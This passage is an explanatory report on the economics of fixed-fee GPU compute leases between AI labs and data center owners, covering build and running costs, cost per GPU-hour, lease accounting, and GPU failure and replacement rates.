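# Fixed-fee compute leases between AI labs and data center owners, and whether they pay off as GPUs lose value

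## What is rented, by whom, and why the fee is fixed

AI labs, the companies that develop frontier AI models, rent much of their computing power. They commonly use fixed-fee leases, in which the customer pays a set monthly or yearly fee for a set amount of capacity, however much of it they use. The data center owner buys the machines, often with borrowed money, and counts on the fees to pay for them. The machines lose value because newer ones do the same work for less money, so both sides are betting on what computing will cost several years after they sign.

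### The cluster and its owners

The customer rents time on a cluster, whose main component is the GPU (graphics processing unit), a chip originally designed for drawing images that now does most of the computation in training and running AI models. "Accelerator" is a broader term that also covers chips such as Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. A large cluster links many thousands of these chips so they can work on one job. CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* describes the other equipment this requires: ordinary processors, very fast network links between racks, storage that can feed data to the chips quickly enough, and liquid cooling.

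A data center's building, electrical gear and cooling plant age far more slowly than its chips. *Building the AI Backbone* (2026), an accounting guide from Uniqus that uses figures from the consultancy McKinsey, puts computing hardware at about 60% of data center spending, power and cooling at about 25%, and land and buildings at about 15%. It gives power and cooling equipment a useful life of 15 to 25 years and buildings 25 to 40. Because these parts last for such different lengths of time, they often have different owners.

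Hyperscalers, the largest general cloud companies, own every layer at many of their sites. Three of them (Amazon, Google and Microsoft) are Anthropic's main cloud suppliers. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, IREN and Nscale, are newer companies whose main business is renting out GPUs. They often rent the building from a landlord and own only what they put inside it. CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds, grew from 10 data centers at the end of 2023 to 43 at the end of 2025.

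SpaceX is unusual in that it trains its own Grok models at its Colossus data centers, which it owns through its AI business, xAI, and also rents part of their capacity to outsiders. It explained this arrangement in its share prospectus, which Willison (2026), a software developer, quoted on his blog. SpaceX presented its deal with Anthropic as a way to earn money from idle capacity, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026). An owner with idle capacity can sensibly accept a fee that would be too low for a company building from scratch for one customer, since its machines might otherwise earn nothing.

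The same company can be an owner at one site and a customer at another. Microsoft owns data centers worldwide and also rents GPUs from IREN and Nscale. *Neoclouds*, by measuredai, describes a site in Texas where Nscale rents the property from a landlord and Microsoft is its main customer. The chipmaker Nvidia has guaranteed the first five years of Nscale's rent, up to $860.3 million. If Nscale becomes insolvent, Microsoft may take over the site lease within 30 days.

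### Why a lab rents

A lab can secure a lot of computing capacity while owning little of it, as Anthropic has done. According to the prospectus it filed for its IPO in October 2026, Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of the year. At the end of June, it had also signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). Other companies raise the money for the leased chips and buildings, which they can do because Anthropic has promised to pay.

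The other reason labs rent is that computing power is scarce. Anthropic told investors that customer demand had consistently exceeded the computing power it could get, and that it had underestimated its own needs in the past. It arranges capacity 12 to 18 months before it becomes available. A lab that wants a large cluster next year must commit to one now, and an owner that already has powered buildings and chips on order can usually deliver it sooner than the lab could build its own from scratch.

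*Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which rent computing power to it, could put their own needs first. All three sell AI products that compete with Anthropic's, have invested in Anthropic, and buy its models. Anthropic has begun leasing chips directly and placing them in dedicated buildings that partners run for it, partly to depend less on these companies.

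### Five ways to get computing power

A fixed-fee lease falls between renting by the hour and owning. These options differ in what the customer pays for and who keeps the chips when the arrangement ends.

| Arrangement | What the customer pays for | Typical length | Who owns the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly cloud rental | The hours it uses | No commitment | The cloud company |
| Fixed-fee lease | Set capacity in a working cluster, used or idle | One to six years | The data center owner |
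| Chip lease | The hardware alone | Three to five years | A finance company or supplier |
| Building lease | Space with power and cooling, but no chips | Up to 20 years | The tenant |
| Purchase | The hardware, outright | Until the buyer sells or scraps it | The buyer |

CoreWeave bills its on-demand customers each month for the hours they used. Its committed customers sign take-or-pay contracts, which require them to pay for the capacity whether or not they use it. These contracts have initial terms of one to six years, and at the end of 2025 their average length, weighted by contract size, was about five years.

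A chip lease covers only the hardware. *AI chip financing*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons, describes a structure in which investors set up a company that buys chips from Nvidia and rents them to a user, and the rent repays the investors. The user still has to find a building, electricity and staff. Under a building lease, the tenant has to find the chips and bears the risk of ageing hardware. Creative Strategies' *Neoclouds* counts this as an advantage for landlords who rent out powered buildings.

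One lab can use several of these arrangements at once. Anthropic's include a cloud contract with SpaceX, a 20-year lease of a roughly 401-megawatt site in Kentucky, and a lease of Google chips from a company set up to buy them, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. A lab's total "compute commitments" can therefore mix five-year promises to pay for chips with 20-year promises to pay for buildings.

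### Leases that are legally services

Most fixed-fee leases are legally contracts for a service. SpaceX calls its contracts with Anthropic "Cloud Services Agreements". Under ASC 842, the US accounting rule on leases, a contract contains a lease only if it gives the customer control of an identified asset for a period of time. A contract probably contains a lease if it names particular racks of GPUs, the owner has no practical right to swap them for others, and the customer alone decides what runs on them and gets nearly all the benefit. If the owner promises only a quantity of computing and can supply it from any machines it chooses, the customer is buying a service. CoreWeave treats its customer contracts as services, saying that they generally either identify no particular hardware or leave CoreWeave in control of it.

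The classification determines where the commitment appears in the customer's accounts. Deloitte's *Shooting for the cloud* explains that a customer whose cloud contract contains a lease must record an asset, the right to use the equipment, and a liability for the payments it owes. A service contract puts no such liability on the balance sheet at the start, and companies generally report the commitment in the notes to their accounts. The classification often depends on judgment. Bloomberg Tax's *AI Data Center Craze Demands Lease Accounting Judgment Calls* (2026) compares two payment companies that use outside data centers. PayPal included them among its leases, while Block booked the costs as product development. The customer pays the same amount under either classification, so the classification has little bearing on whether a contract pays off.

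### From a monthly fee to a comparable price

Companies may announce these contracts in dollars a month, total dollars over several years, number of chips, or megawatts, so comparing them requires some conversion. As an invented example, suppose a lab pays $200 million a month for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs.

A GPU-hour is the use of one GPU for one hour. A year has 8,760 hours, so an average month has 730, and the cluster supplies 73 million GPU-hours a month:

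$200 million ÷ (100,000 GPUs × 730 hours) = $2.74 per GPU-hour

That is the price of each hour the GPUs are available to the lab. If the lab uses them only 70% of the time, each hour of use costs it $3.91. An hourly customer pays only for the hours it takes, so a lab comparing an hourly price with a fixed fee has to guess how much it will use the GPUs.

Owners often state the size of a cluster in megawatts, because electricity limits how much equipment a site can hold. An IT megawatt is a megawatt of power available to the computing equipment itself. A facility megawatt is a megawatt for the whole site, including cooling and electrical losses. Say that each GPU in the example, with its share of the processors, network and storage, draws 2 kilowatts. The cluster then needs 200 IT megawatts. If cooling and losses add a quarter, the site needs 250 facility megawatts. The yearly fee is $2.4 billion,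 which gives two prices for one contract:

$2.4 billion ÷ 200 = $12 million per IT megawatt-year

$2.4 billion ÷ 250 = $9.6 million per facility megawatt-year

Comparing the IT price of one contract with the facility price of another introduces a gap of a fifth that has nothing to do with the terms either customer negotiated. Even after careful conversion, these prices compare contracts fairly only when the chips are of similar age and type, because a newer GPU does more work in an hour than an older one, and usually more work per megawatt.

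### Why a dollar next year is worth less

The owner spends most of its money before the first full fee arrives. The lenders and shareholders who supply that money require a yearly return on it, and the rate they require is the owner's cost of capital. If the rate is 7% a year, $93.46 invested today has to become $100 in a year. Read backwards, $100 due in a year is worth $93.46 today:

$100 ÷ 1.07 = $93.46

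The result is the present value of the payment. Money due in two years is divided by 1.07 twice, money due in three years is divided three times, and so on, so a payment of the same size has a lower present value the later it is due.

The effect is large over a long contract. Five years of the invented lease add up to $12 billion in fees. If each year's $2.4 billion arrives at the end of the year, the five payments have a present value of $9.84 billion at 7% and $8.65 billion at 12%, a rate investors might ask of a riskier owner. If the owner had spent $9 billion on the cluster, the fees would cover that spending at 7% but not at 12%, before any electricity costs. Accountants value leases the same way. CoreWeave, for example, records what it owes its own landlords at the present value of the remaining payments.

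### What each side gets and gives up

A fixed fee gives the owner a predictable income to borrow against. According to Lockwood's notes on CoreWeave, the company usually signs a customer first, then borrows to buy the GPUs that customer will use. The GPUs and the contract secure the loan, and the customer's payments pay it off by the time the contract ends. Under some of these loans, the customer's money goes first into a restricted account, which covers operating costs, administrative fees and debt payments before CoreWeave can spend the rest. The company told shareholders that it cut its average cost of debt by more than three percentage points in 2025, which saves roughly $700 million a year. It credits its practice of building against signed contracts, though lenders' enthusiasm for AI may also have helped.

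In return, the owner gives up the chance to charge more if GPUs become scarcer, and it ties a great deal of equipment to very few customers. A single customer supplied 67% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025. The owner's own obligations may also outlast the customer's. Creative Strategies sees a mismatch between CoreWeave's long data center leases and its shorter customer contracts, so when a customer leaves, CoreWeave still owes rent on the building and has to fill it with older GPUs.

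A multi-year lease gives the lab capacity it can plan around, lately at a lower price than short-term renters pay. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took delivery of $5.0 billion of computing power under short-term commitments. According to the amended prospectus examined in *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), this cost "significantly more" than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts. Computing absorbed 58 cents of each dollar of revenue that quarter, up from 48 cents the quarter before, and the company named the short-term capacity as the main reason for its lower operating margin. These prices come from a time of shortage, and in a glut a short-term renter could well pay less than a lab that had signed for five years.

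The lab gives up the freedom to stop paying. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from business customers who pay for what they use. Many of its customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June 2026, those customers had contracted for about $10.8 billion of future purchases, while Anthropic had fixed or minimum purchase commitments of about $265.6 billion. If demand for its models fell, its income could shrink within weeks while most of its computing bill stayed the same.

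Some contracts fix the fee but let either side leave on short notice. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, but either company can end the agreement on 90 days' notice. A lender can therefore rely on three months of that income much more than on three years of it. The monthly fee alone doesn't determine whether such a lease pays off. For the owner, the fees collected while the customer is bound, plus whatever the GPUs earn afterwards, must cover its spending and its cost of capital. For the lab, leasing at that fee must be a better choice than buying the machines, waiting for newer ones, or renting for a shorter time.

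## What a large GPU cluster costs to build and run

Most of the cost of a GPU cluster is the computing hardware. In the Texas cluster that IREN is building for Microsoft, the servers cost about twice as much as the data center around them. Electricity is roughly 7% of the yearly cost when that cost includes a return on the money invested, so the owner saves little if the customer leaves the machines idle.

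IREN's project is a good starting point because the company has disclosed the costs of both the data center and the servers. The estimate below is for one IT megawatt of a similar cluster.

### Land, building, power and cooling

IREN's four new data centers, Horizon 1 to 4, will supply about 200 megawatts to computing equipment, according to TechInformed's *Microsoft signs $9.7 billion IREN deal for Nvidia GB300 capacity*. IREN puts their cost at $14 million to $16 million a megawatt, or $2.8 billion to $3.2 billion in all.

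That is expensive for a data center. The property firm JLL forecasts an average construction cost of $11.3 million a megawatt worldwide in 2026, up 6% in a year, as Quartz (2026) reports. On an earnings call in November 2025, IREN's chief commercial officer, Kent Draper, said part of the difference pays for a network that lets 100 megawatts of GPUs work as one cluster, which not every customer will need. IREN can also repair any part of the buildings' power and cooling without shutting them down. The racks going in now draw about 135 kilowatts, but the halls can take racks that draw up to 200, so IREN should be able to install hotter chips later without rebuilding.

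Electrical equipment is usually the largest cost in this layer. *Terrestrial Data Center Infrastructure Cost*, an anonymous estimate, puts switchgear, transformers, backup generators and other electrical equipment at $4 million to $8 million per IT megawatt, and the building, site and land together at $2.5 million to $4 million. Cooling makes up much of the rest. The source is weak, but its central total of $12.5 million per megawatt falls between JLL's average and IREN's figure.

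Reusing an existing building can cut the cost sharply. IREN is converting halls in British Columbia from bitcoin mining to AI, mostly by replacing the mining machines with standard racks. Draper said the conversion itself costs little, but backup power and cooling add about $2 million a megawatt if a customer needs them. These halls use air-cooled GPUs and suit customers who want 500 to 4,000 of them, so they are a poor substitute for Horizon. SpaceX's Colossus 1 is a much larger conversion. xAI filled a closed Electrolux factory in Memphis with 100,000 GPUs in 122 days, according to Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster*.

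An owner that rents its building pays rent instead of this construction cost. IREN charges its own cloud business $130 a month for each kilowatt, rising over time, and regards that as a market rate:

$130 × 1,000 kilowatts × 12 months = $1.56 million per megawatt-year

### Servers, networking and storage

IREN agreed to buy the computing hardware from Dell for $5.8 billion, or $29.0 million a megawatt. It put the GPU spending at nearly the same amount, $5.81 billion, in June 2026, when it secured a $3.65 billion debt package backed by the contract, according to The Block's *IREN delivers first of four AI cloud deployments to Microsoft* (2026).

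The order covers 76,000 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs, which works out at about $76,300 each. That is well above the price of a bare chip because the order also includes servers, cables and software (Foxley, 2025, *IREN signs Microsoft to $9.7 billion cloud compute deal, stock extends 21%*). Draper said GPUs make up the vast majority of the total, but the fast network linking them also costs a lot. He didn't know whether IREN could reuse that network with later GPUs. If it can't, replacing the GPUs will mean replacing nearly everything in the Dell order.

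Published estimates rarely list storage separately. The research group Epoch AI has a detailed cost model of a one-gigawatt American data center, which takes its hardware prices from public estimates by the consultancy SemiAnalysis. Epoch counts everything in the cluster except the servers as networking, so its networking figure includes storage.

The number of GPUs that fit in a megawatt matters as much as their price. IREN's 200 megawatts divided by 76,000 GPUs gives 2.63 kilowatts per GPU, or 380 GPUs per IT megawatt. A rack of 72 GB300s draws about 135 kilowatts, or 1.9 kilowatts per GPU. The remaining 0.7 kilowatts or so covers network equipment, storage, other machines and spare capacity. Using the rack figure alone would give 533 GPUs per megawatt and understate the cost of housing and powering each one by almost a third.

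### Comparing estimates on one power basis

Together, the two layers cost IREN $43 million to $45 million per IT megawatt, or $8.6 billion to $9.0 billion for the project. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) gave a typical cost of $44 million, including $30 million for IT hardware. IREN's costs therefore look ordinary for a cluster of this generation.

More recent estimates are higher. Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang said in October 2026 that a gigawatt of AI infrastructure costs about $50 billion, or $50 million a megawatt. Two days later, Bank of America put the cost at $49 million a megawatt in general and about $57 million at AI-focused sites. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares these numbers with IREN's and points out that Huang was counting facility power. IREN has 1.6 facility megawatts for every IT megawatt, and the table uses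 that ratio to convert each estimate. It shows Bank of America's figures both ways because the bank could have meant either kind of megawatt.

| Estimate | Per IT megawatt | Per facility megawatt |
|---|---|---|
| IREN's build for Microsoft | $43m–$45m | $27m–$28m |
| Epoch AI, typical site in 2025 | $44m | $28m |
| Bank of America, if it counts IT power | $49m–$57m | $31m–$36m |
| Bank of America, if it counts facility power | $78m–$91m | $49m–$57m |
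| Huang | $80m | $50m |

Huang's figure is nearly 80% above IREN's when both are measured on the same basis, compared with 11% to 16% before conversion. Part of that gap comes from the ratio used to convert them. IREN's 1.6 is high, and Epoch finds that 1.3 is more typical, which would lower Huang's figure to $65 million per IT megawatt and put Epoch's own estimate nearer $30 million per facility megawatt. Huang may also have had newer and more expensive chips in mind. The manufacturer Foxconn estimates $47 billion a gigawatt for data centers that use Vera Rubin, the generation after the GB300, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. IREN's figure is the better guide to the cost of a GB300 cluster because it is based on a purchase order, while Huang's is a round number from a company that sells most of the equipment. But IREN's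 is probably too low for a cluster ordered today.

### What SpaceX spent on Colossus

SpaceX's data centers in and around Memphis are larger than IREN's, and SpaceX discloses much less about their cost. Its filings list roughly 100,000 H100s (an older Nvidia GPU), 110,000 GB200s and 110,000 GB300s, plus at least 220,000 more GB300s that it planned to add. The Decoder's *SpaceX's ambitious compute goals could require over two million Nvidia Rubin GPUs* puts the total of these at about 540,000. Measured AI gives 770,000, but SpaceX's own figures are safer to rely on.

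Epoch AI estimated each site's power and cost from satellite images, cooling equipment and company disclosures. The table combines Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) and *Colossus 2* (2026).

| Site | IT power | Estimated cost | Cost per IT megawatt | Nvidia GPU types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, June 2026 | 340 MW | $12.9bn | $37.9m | H100, H200, B200 |
| Colossus 2, August 2026 | 946 MW | $35.8bn | $37.8m | B200, B300 |
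| Colossus 2, projected for early 2027 | 1,531 MW | $58.0bn | $37.9m | B200, B300 |

(The B200 and B300 are the GPUs inside the GB200 and GB300, which package them with an ordinary processor.)

The cost per megawatt is almost identical in all three rows, even though one site is a converted factory with many older chips and the other has newer ones. Epoch probably multiplies each site's power by a standard cost. If so, these figures are good evidence of the sites' size but weak evidence of whether SpaceX builds more cheaply than anyone else.

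SpaceX's accounts provide a partial check on Epoch's figures. *The Eye-Watering Sum SpaceX Spent Last Year Reveals What's Really Coming Next* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the company's AI business made capital investments of $12.7 billion in 2025 and $7.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Adding the $5.6 billion that the prospectus lists for 2024 brings the total to about $26 billion. *SpaceX Reports Lots of Red Ink and Makes Big Promises* (Peers) reports that the whole company invested another $18.4 billion in the second quarter of 2026, mostly in AI data centers. Even if all of that went to AI, the total by the end of June would be about $44 billion. Epoch's figures for the two sites add up to $48.7 billion, although its figure for Colossus 2 is from August.

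The totals are close enough to make Epoch's estimates plausible, but they don't establish what either site cost. SpaceX reports one number for all of its AI investment, without separating Colossus 1 from Colossus 2, or GPUs from buildings and turbines. That number can include equipment for future buildings and leave out chips that SpaceX leases or hasn't yet paid for. On the company's first earnings call since going public, executives discussed the return on computing investments without saying whether the cost included power, cooling, land and financing (Bavto, 2026).

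An early draft of SpaceX's prospectus put the cost of the first two clusters at Colossus 2 at $2.7 million a megawatt, but the company later deleted the figure, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing*. Morningstar calculated that a customer paying what Anthropic pays would cover even twice that cost in 2.2 months. But the $2.7 million almost certainly leaves out the GPUs, since IREN paid more than ten times as much per megawatt for its servers alone, so the calculation covers the building and its equipment at most. In its published prospectus, SpaceX still claimed an advantage in "both cost efficiency and deployment speed at scale", though there is not much evidence for the cost advantage and good evidence only for the speed.

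### Electricity

Electricity is the easiest running cost to estimate:

Yearly cost = IT power × overhead × hours in the year × price

The overhead is the site's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses, a ratio that engineers call power usage effectiveness, or PUE. For one IT megawatt with 20% overhead, running all year at $70 a megawatt-hour (7 cents a kilowatt-hour), the bill is:

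1 × 1.2 × 8,760 × $70 = $735,840

This overhead is a yearly average. The ratio of facility to IT power in the last comparison is based on peak capacity, so it has to allow for the hottest day and some margin. Epoch, for example, uses 1.14 for energy and about 1.3 for capacity. Using IREN's 1.6 to calculate energy use would overstate the electricity bill by about a third compared with a 20% overhead.

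The formula also assumes that the machines always draw their full rated power, whereas Epoch assumes they average 71% of it. At that average, with Epoch's lower overhead and a price of 8.34 cents a kilowatt-hour, a megawatt costs about $0.59 million a year in electricity. At the high end, *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* reports an analyst's estimate of $1.3 billion a year for a gigawatt, or $1.3 million a megawatt. The analyst used a price of 15 cents a kilowatt-hour, about twice the price used in the other estimates.

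IREN has paid much less for electricity. Zacks reports a net cost of 4.6 cents a kilowatt-hour in the third quarter of 2025, which would put the annual bill at about $0.48 million per IT megawatt. But IREN was then mainly a bitcoin miner, and miners can shut down when electricity becomes expensive, whereas a cluster leased around the clock has to keep running.

### Grid power or gas turbines

Many owners generate their own electricity on site, because connecting a large data center to the grid can take years. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, estimate that an American project takes about 18 months to begin operating with on-site power and 30 months if it waits for the grid. They modeled a 100-megawatt site over 12 years and calculated how much various setbacks would reduce its value:

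| Change | Loss in value of a 100-megawatt site |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | $543m |
| Electricity price doubles | $441m |
| Cost of on-site turbines doubles | $168m |
| Price of natural gas doubles | $20m |

The last two rows apply only to a site that burns gas until its grid connection is ready. Doubling the price of turbines costs $168 million, so the turbines must cost about that much, or $1.7 million a megawatt, ignoring tax. Gas matters little in the model because the site burns it for a fairly short time.

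Whether gas power is more expensive than grid power depends on how long the turbines stay in use. Suppose fuel costs $35 per megawatt-hour and upkeep costs $10. If the turbines run for 15 years and their owner requires a 10% return, the equipment adds about $21, for a total of $66, close to the $70 grid price in the example above. If they run for one year and are then worthless, the equipment adds about $176, for a total of $221. That year of power would cost $1.6 million more than grid power for each IT megawatt.

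Even that would be worth paying to open a year earlier if a year's delay costs $5.4 million a megawatt, as it does in the model. But Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that GPUs initially rent for $10 an hour, a figure based on prices for customers who make no long commitment. An owner that has already agreed to a lower fee for several years loses less by opening late. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also note that chips usually arrive near the end of construction, so a delay in getting power doesn't have to leave billions of dollars of GPUs idle.

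SpaceX has gone further with on-site power than almost anyone. Measured AI puts the gas plant serving its Memphis sites at 1.2 gigawatts. The company placed turbines for Colossus 2 over the state line in Mississippi, and Epoch suggests it may have done so to get approval sooner. It is also installing 5.9 gigawatt-hours of batteries there, according to Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026) in *Elon Is Doing It Again*. They describe SpaceX moving mobile turbines between sites, which spreads the cost over more years of use. It has also tried to buy hundreds of nearby homes, partly in response to noise complaints. Epoch's general cost model assumes grid power, so it excludes these expenses.

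### Staff, repairs and insurance

Owners rarely publish their non-electricity operating costs separately, but IREN's forecast for its Microsoft contract allows an estimate. IREN expects to keep 85% of the contract's revenue after paying for power, wages, maintenance, insurance and other direct costs. The other 15% of $1.94 billion a year is $291 million a year, or about $1.46 million per IT megawatt. Subtracting $0.74 million for electricity leaves $0.72 million for everything else.

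Another anonymous estimate, *Terrestrial Compute Total Cost of Ownership*, puts staff, maintenance, property tax and insurance at nearly the same figure, $0.75 million per megawatt-year, with a range of $0.5 million to $1.1 million. If IREN pays less than $70 a megawatt-hour for electricity, its other costs must be higher, but the total stays the same. That total is a forecast made before any of the machines were running, and it excludes IREN's head office costs.

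AI clusters cost more to look after than ordinary data centers. In *Benchmarking capex and opex in the global data centre market* (2026), KPMG expects dense equipment to need more specialist staff and more complex maintenance. It also warns that insurers may charge more, or exclude some risks, when so much valuable equipment is in one place. The analyst who estimated electricity at 15 cents a kilowatt-hour put staffing at only 8 to 10 people for a 20-gigawatt complex, which is hard to believe for a site that would contain millions of GPUs.

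Taxes depend heavily on location. Epoch assumes no sales tax because most states exempt data center equipment. Without an exemption, an 8% tax on IREN's servers would add $2.3 million per megawatt, more than three years of electricity costs. In the model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, losing typical state tax incentives costs a 100-megawatt site $338 million.

### Turning the total into a cost per GPU-hour

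To compare a cluster's cost with a rental price, the owner has to convert what it spends at the start into a yearly amount. Simply dividing the cost by the years of use would leave out the cost of capital. A capital recovery factor includes it, in the same way that equal mortgage payments cover both the loan and the interest. For a yearly cost of capital *r* and a life of *n* years, it is:

Capital recovery factor = *r* ÷ (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*)

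At a 10% discount rate over five years, the capital recovery factor is 0.264, so an owner that spends $29.0 million on servers needs $7.65 million a year. Five such payments, each due at the end of a year, have a present value of $29.0 million.

The 10% is an assumption. Cape Fear Advisors finds that IREN borrows at 7.05% to 7.12% for the Microsoft project and at 9.0% for projects with less creditworthy customers, and shareholders normally expect more than lenders. The example also assumes that the hardware lasts five years and the data center 15, and that both are then worth nothing. The full formula is:

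Cost per GPU-hour = (hardware × its factor + data center × its factor + electricity + other running costs) ÷ (GPUs × 8,760)

With 380 GPUs, each IT megawatt supplies about 3.33 million GPU-hours a year.

| Layer | Cost to build, per IT megawatt | Cost per year | Cost per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers and networking | $29.0m | $7.65m | $2.30 |
| Land, building, power and cooling | $15.0m | $1.97m | $0.59 |
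| Electricity | – | $0.74m | $0.22 |
| Staff, repairs, insurance and other | – | $0.72m | $0.22 |
| Total | $44.0m | $11.08m | $3.33 |

This is the cost of each hour the GPUs are available. If breakdowns and repairs take them out of service 5% of the time, each remaining hour costs $3.50. When a customer pays part of the fee in advance, as Microsoft does, the owner has less to finance, which lowers the owner's cost.

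Epoch's model gives a lower figure of $8.5 million per IT megawatt-year. It assumes a hyperscaler, which can raise money more cheaply than a neocloud, and uses the older GB200. Epoch's recovery factors are 0.24 for servers and 0.13 for the facility. Applying them to IREN's costs would reduce the total only to about $10.4 million, so most of the difference must come from cheaper equipment and lower running costs. Epoch's model updates one that Amelia Michael built for a 100-megawatt site. GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?* used Michael's model to compare costs in the United States and the United Arab Emirates. The totals were similar, which is less surprising given how much of the money goes on hardware that costs about the same everywhere.

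### Why simple formulas come out too low

Many estimates of hourly cost leave out the return on capital. Zhuang, Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, count only depreciation, electricity and maintenance. They spread the price of an A800, an older Nvidia GPU that costs about $16,900, over three years to get $0.64 an hour. Adding $0.08 for electricity and $0.06 for maintenance brings the total to about $0.78. They acknowledge that this excludes the host server, rack, networking and labor. Requiring a 10% return on the GPU alone would raise the total to about $0.91.

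Leaving out the cost of capital matters more for a complete cluster. Without it, the cost in the IREN example falls from $3.33 to $2.48 per GPU-hour. That $0.85 difference is almost four times the cost of the electricity. An owner charging $2.48 would get its money back after running the building for 15 years and replacing the servers every five, but its investors would earn no return.

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the rest of the example as it was.

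| Input | Less favorable | More favorable |
|---|---|---|
| Life of the hardware: 3 or 7 years | $4.53 | $2.82 |
| Price of the hardware: 20% higher or lower | $3.79 | $2.87 |
| Cost of capital: 12% or 7% | $3.52 | $3.06 |
| Data center: $20m or $11.3m a megawatt | $3.53 | $3.18 |
| Electricity: $140 or $35 a megawatt-hour | $3.55 | $3.22 |
| Other running costs: $1.1m or $0.5m a megawatt-year | $3.44 | $3.26 |

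Doubling the price of electricity adds less to the hourly cost than a 10% increase in the price of the servers. An owner can't do much about either once it has signed a lease and ordered the equipment. It knows what it paid for the servers but not how long they will bring in revenue, and their useful life affects the hourly cost more than anything else in the table. Similarly, in Epoch's model, a gigawatt costs about $13 billion a year if the IT equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven.

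## How long GPUs work and how long the accounts say they last

In the cost estimate for IREN's cluster, the hardware's lifespan affected the hourly cost more than anything else, but people disagree widely about how long the hardware lasts. GPUs in data centers often run for seven years or more. Most large owners spread the cost of their GPUs over five or six years, and the investor Michael Burry has argued for two or three.

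Part of the disagreement comes from confusing a GPU's physical life, which is how long it keeps working, with its book life, which is the number of years over which a company spreads its cost in its accounts. An owner can't tell from either number how long a GPU will be worth running, because one that works perfectly can still earn too little to justify its electricity and space.

### What the 9% failure rate counts

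McNulty (2026), in *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth*, writes that modern data center GPUs fail at roughly 9% a year, or about 50 a day in a cluster of 200,000. The figure comes from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), in which Meta described training a large model on 16,384 H100s. Over 54 days, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions. It attributed 148 to faulty GPUs and 72 to HBM3, the fast memory packaged with each GPU. Extended to a full year, that gives:

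(148 + 72) ÷ 16,384 × (365 ÷ 54) = 9.1%

But Meta was counting interrupted jobs, not broken GPUs. Thousands of GPUs work in sync during a training run, so a fault in one can stop them all, even if that GPU works normally after a restart. The same bad GPU can also stop the job several times before anyone finds it. Counting all 419 interruptions would give a "failure rate" of 17%, but that would include interruptions caused by software bugs and network cables.

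Many faults leave the hardware usable. *Leto* (2026), a paper on a faster way to restart training, separates failures that need only a restart from those that need a reset, repair or replacement. It cites a study of 256 GPUs in which restarting the training software resolved 73% of failures.

Meta's newer figures are also lower. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers in a job on about 32,000 GPUs, compared with about 3.8 in the Llama 3 run, assuming eight GPUs per server. Faults in GPU memory and computing caused 30% of the newer interruptions, so the calculation that gave 9% now gives about 3%. Some GPU faults may now be counted under "PCIe device", but including that whole category raises the rate only to about 5%. Meta also traced 37 interruptions caused by corrupted numbers to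 seven servers.

Most of the GPUs survive these interruptions, but training jobs still lose a lot of working time. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a job on 100,000 GPUs would fail every 18 minutes and take 10 minutes to recover, leaving 44% of the time for training. Their new recovery method raised that to 80%.

### How many GPUs owners replace

The best figures on GPU replacement come from Delta, a computing system at the University of Illinois. *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) covers Delta's A100s, which Nvidia launched in 2020, and its newer H100s.

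| GPU | Number installed | Period | Replaced | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 448 | 895 days | 4 | 0.36% |
| H100 | 608 | 146 days | 2 | 0.82% |

Six replacements are too few to give a precise rate. With only two H100s replaced, the true H100 rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1% to 3% a year. Delta's GPUs were also used less heavily than those in a busy AI cluster, with average utilization of 51% for the A100s and 41% for the H100s. The count excludes faulty hardware that staff replaced during an initial testing period. In a new cluster, either the owner or the supplier has to pay for those early failures.

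The H100s' weak point was memory, where they had uncorrectable errors 3.2 times as often as the A100s, probably in part because each H100 has 96 gigabytes of memory instead of 40. Both H100s that were replaced had memory faults, while the four replaced A100s had failed to start up.

Evidence from a much larger machine also points to a low rate of serious faults. In *Understanding GPU Memory Corruption at Extreme Scale*, Oles, Schmedding and colleagues (2024) examined Summit, a supercomputer with 27,756 V100s, the generation before the A100. Between January 2020 and May 2022, 112 of the V100s (0.4%) had a double-bit memory error, which the GPU can detect but not correct. Of the 33 that had more than one, the operators took 11 out of service. The errors didn't become more frequent over the period, although heavily used GPUs were more prone to them. The 0.4% covers only one kind of fault, so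 the full replacement rate must have been higher.

*DumpsterCluster* (2026) describes a cluster of 128 old V100s that had 58 incidents in a year. Fifty needed only a restart or reset, and the other eight required replacing five CPUs, two network cards and one GPU. The one replaced GPU was 0.8% of the total, close to the H100 figure from Delta.

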